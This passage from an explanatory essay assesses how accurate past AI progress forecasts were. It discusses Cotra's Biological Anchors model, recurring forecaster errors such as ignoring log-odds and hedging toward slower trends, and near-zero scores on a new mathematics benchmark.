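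Some forecasts were about right. In a survey six years before ChatGPT, 352 AI scientists estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later judged their overall view of progress "just right". Most forecasters in Todd's comparison also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### Models driven by compute

In 2020 Cotra published *Biological Anchors*, a model that estimated how much compute it would take to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. She based the estimate partly on comparisons with the human brain, then projected when developers could afford that much compute, with a central date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses a later check of the model's inputs to show that her figures were close for spending and chip prices but far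 too low for algorithmic progress. She assumed that methods would become 30% more efficient a year, and the later estimate was 200%.

Differences in yearly growth add up over such long periods. Suppose AGI needs a million times more effective compute than developers have now, and physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year. Closing the gap would take about nine years if methods improve 30% a year, and about six if they improve 200% a year.

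Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to reach the same performance halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She adjusted this rate down because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined task than on general ability. Her argument was reasonable, but progress at the frontier was faster than she estimated. Nobody can yet check her forecast of when AGI will arrive, so this check supports the model's approach to compute but doesn't establish how much compute AGI needs.

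### Errors that recur

Several of these forecasters treated percentage points as equal steps. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is like going from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. In log-odds, the three steps are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2, respectively. Forecasts that add a fixed number of points each year are therefore too low near the bottom of a benchmark, as with MATH, and can be too high near its ceiling.

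Forecasters also tended to hedge toward the slower trend. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the rates before and after 2024. Cotra did something similar in January 2026, and in her 2020 model she lowered the estimate from her main source. Hedging makes sense when a change might be temporary, and it would have worked if progress had slowed again.

Outdated starting points made the errors worse. The revenue figure in the 2025 survey was four months old, and the true starting total was about $6.4 billion. Even from that total, the two- to threefold growth many respondents assumed would have given at most $19 billion, so the outdated figure explains only part of the error. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters first gave a 95th percentile of 55% for MATH in 2024, apparently unaware that Minerva had just scored 50%.

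Forecasters' ranges are also usually too narrow. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for 90% intervals on questions such as how AI would rank in a programming contest. Their ranges were so narrow and far apart that no answer could fall within more than half of them.

The recent misses don't justify raising every estimate. Most of them cover the same two years and share a cause, the faster trend after 2024, so they are closer to one surprise than to a dozen independent ones. Raising every forecast for 2025 would have made those for FrontierMath, RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified less accurate.

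Scores on the next mathematics benchmark are still near zero, at the bottom of the curve, where forecasting is hardest. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five models on 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. With so few successes, the 95% interval for Astra's score runs from under 1% to about 10%, so even its starting point on the curve is uncertain by more than three units of log-odds.
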